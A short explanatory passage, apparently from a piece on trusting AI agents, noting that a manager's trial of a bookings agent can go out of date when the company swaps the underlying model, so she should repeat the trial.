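This evidence can go out of date suddenly. Dan will be much the same person next month, but a company can replace the model behind the bookings agent overnight without changing the agent's name. The new model may accept the same five steps in the same words and still act differently, so the manager should repeat her trial when the model changes.
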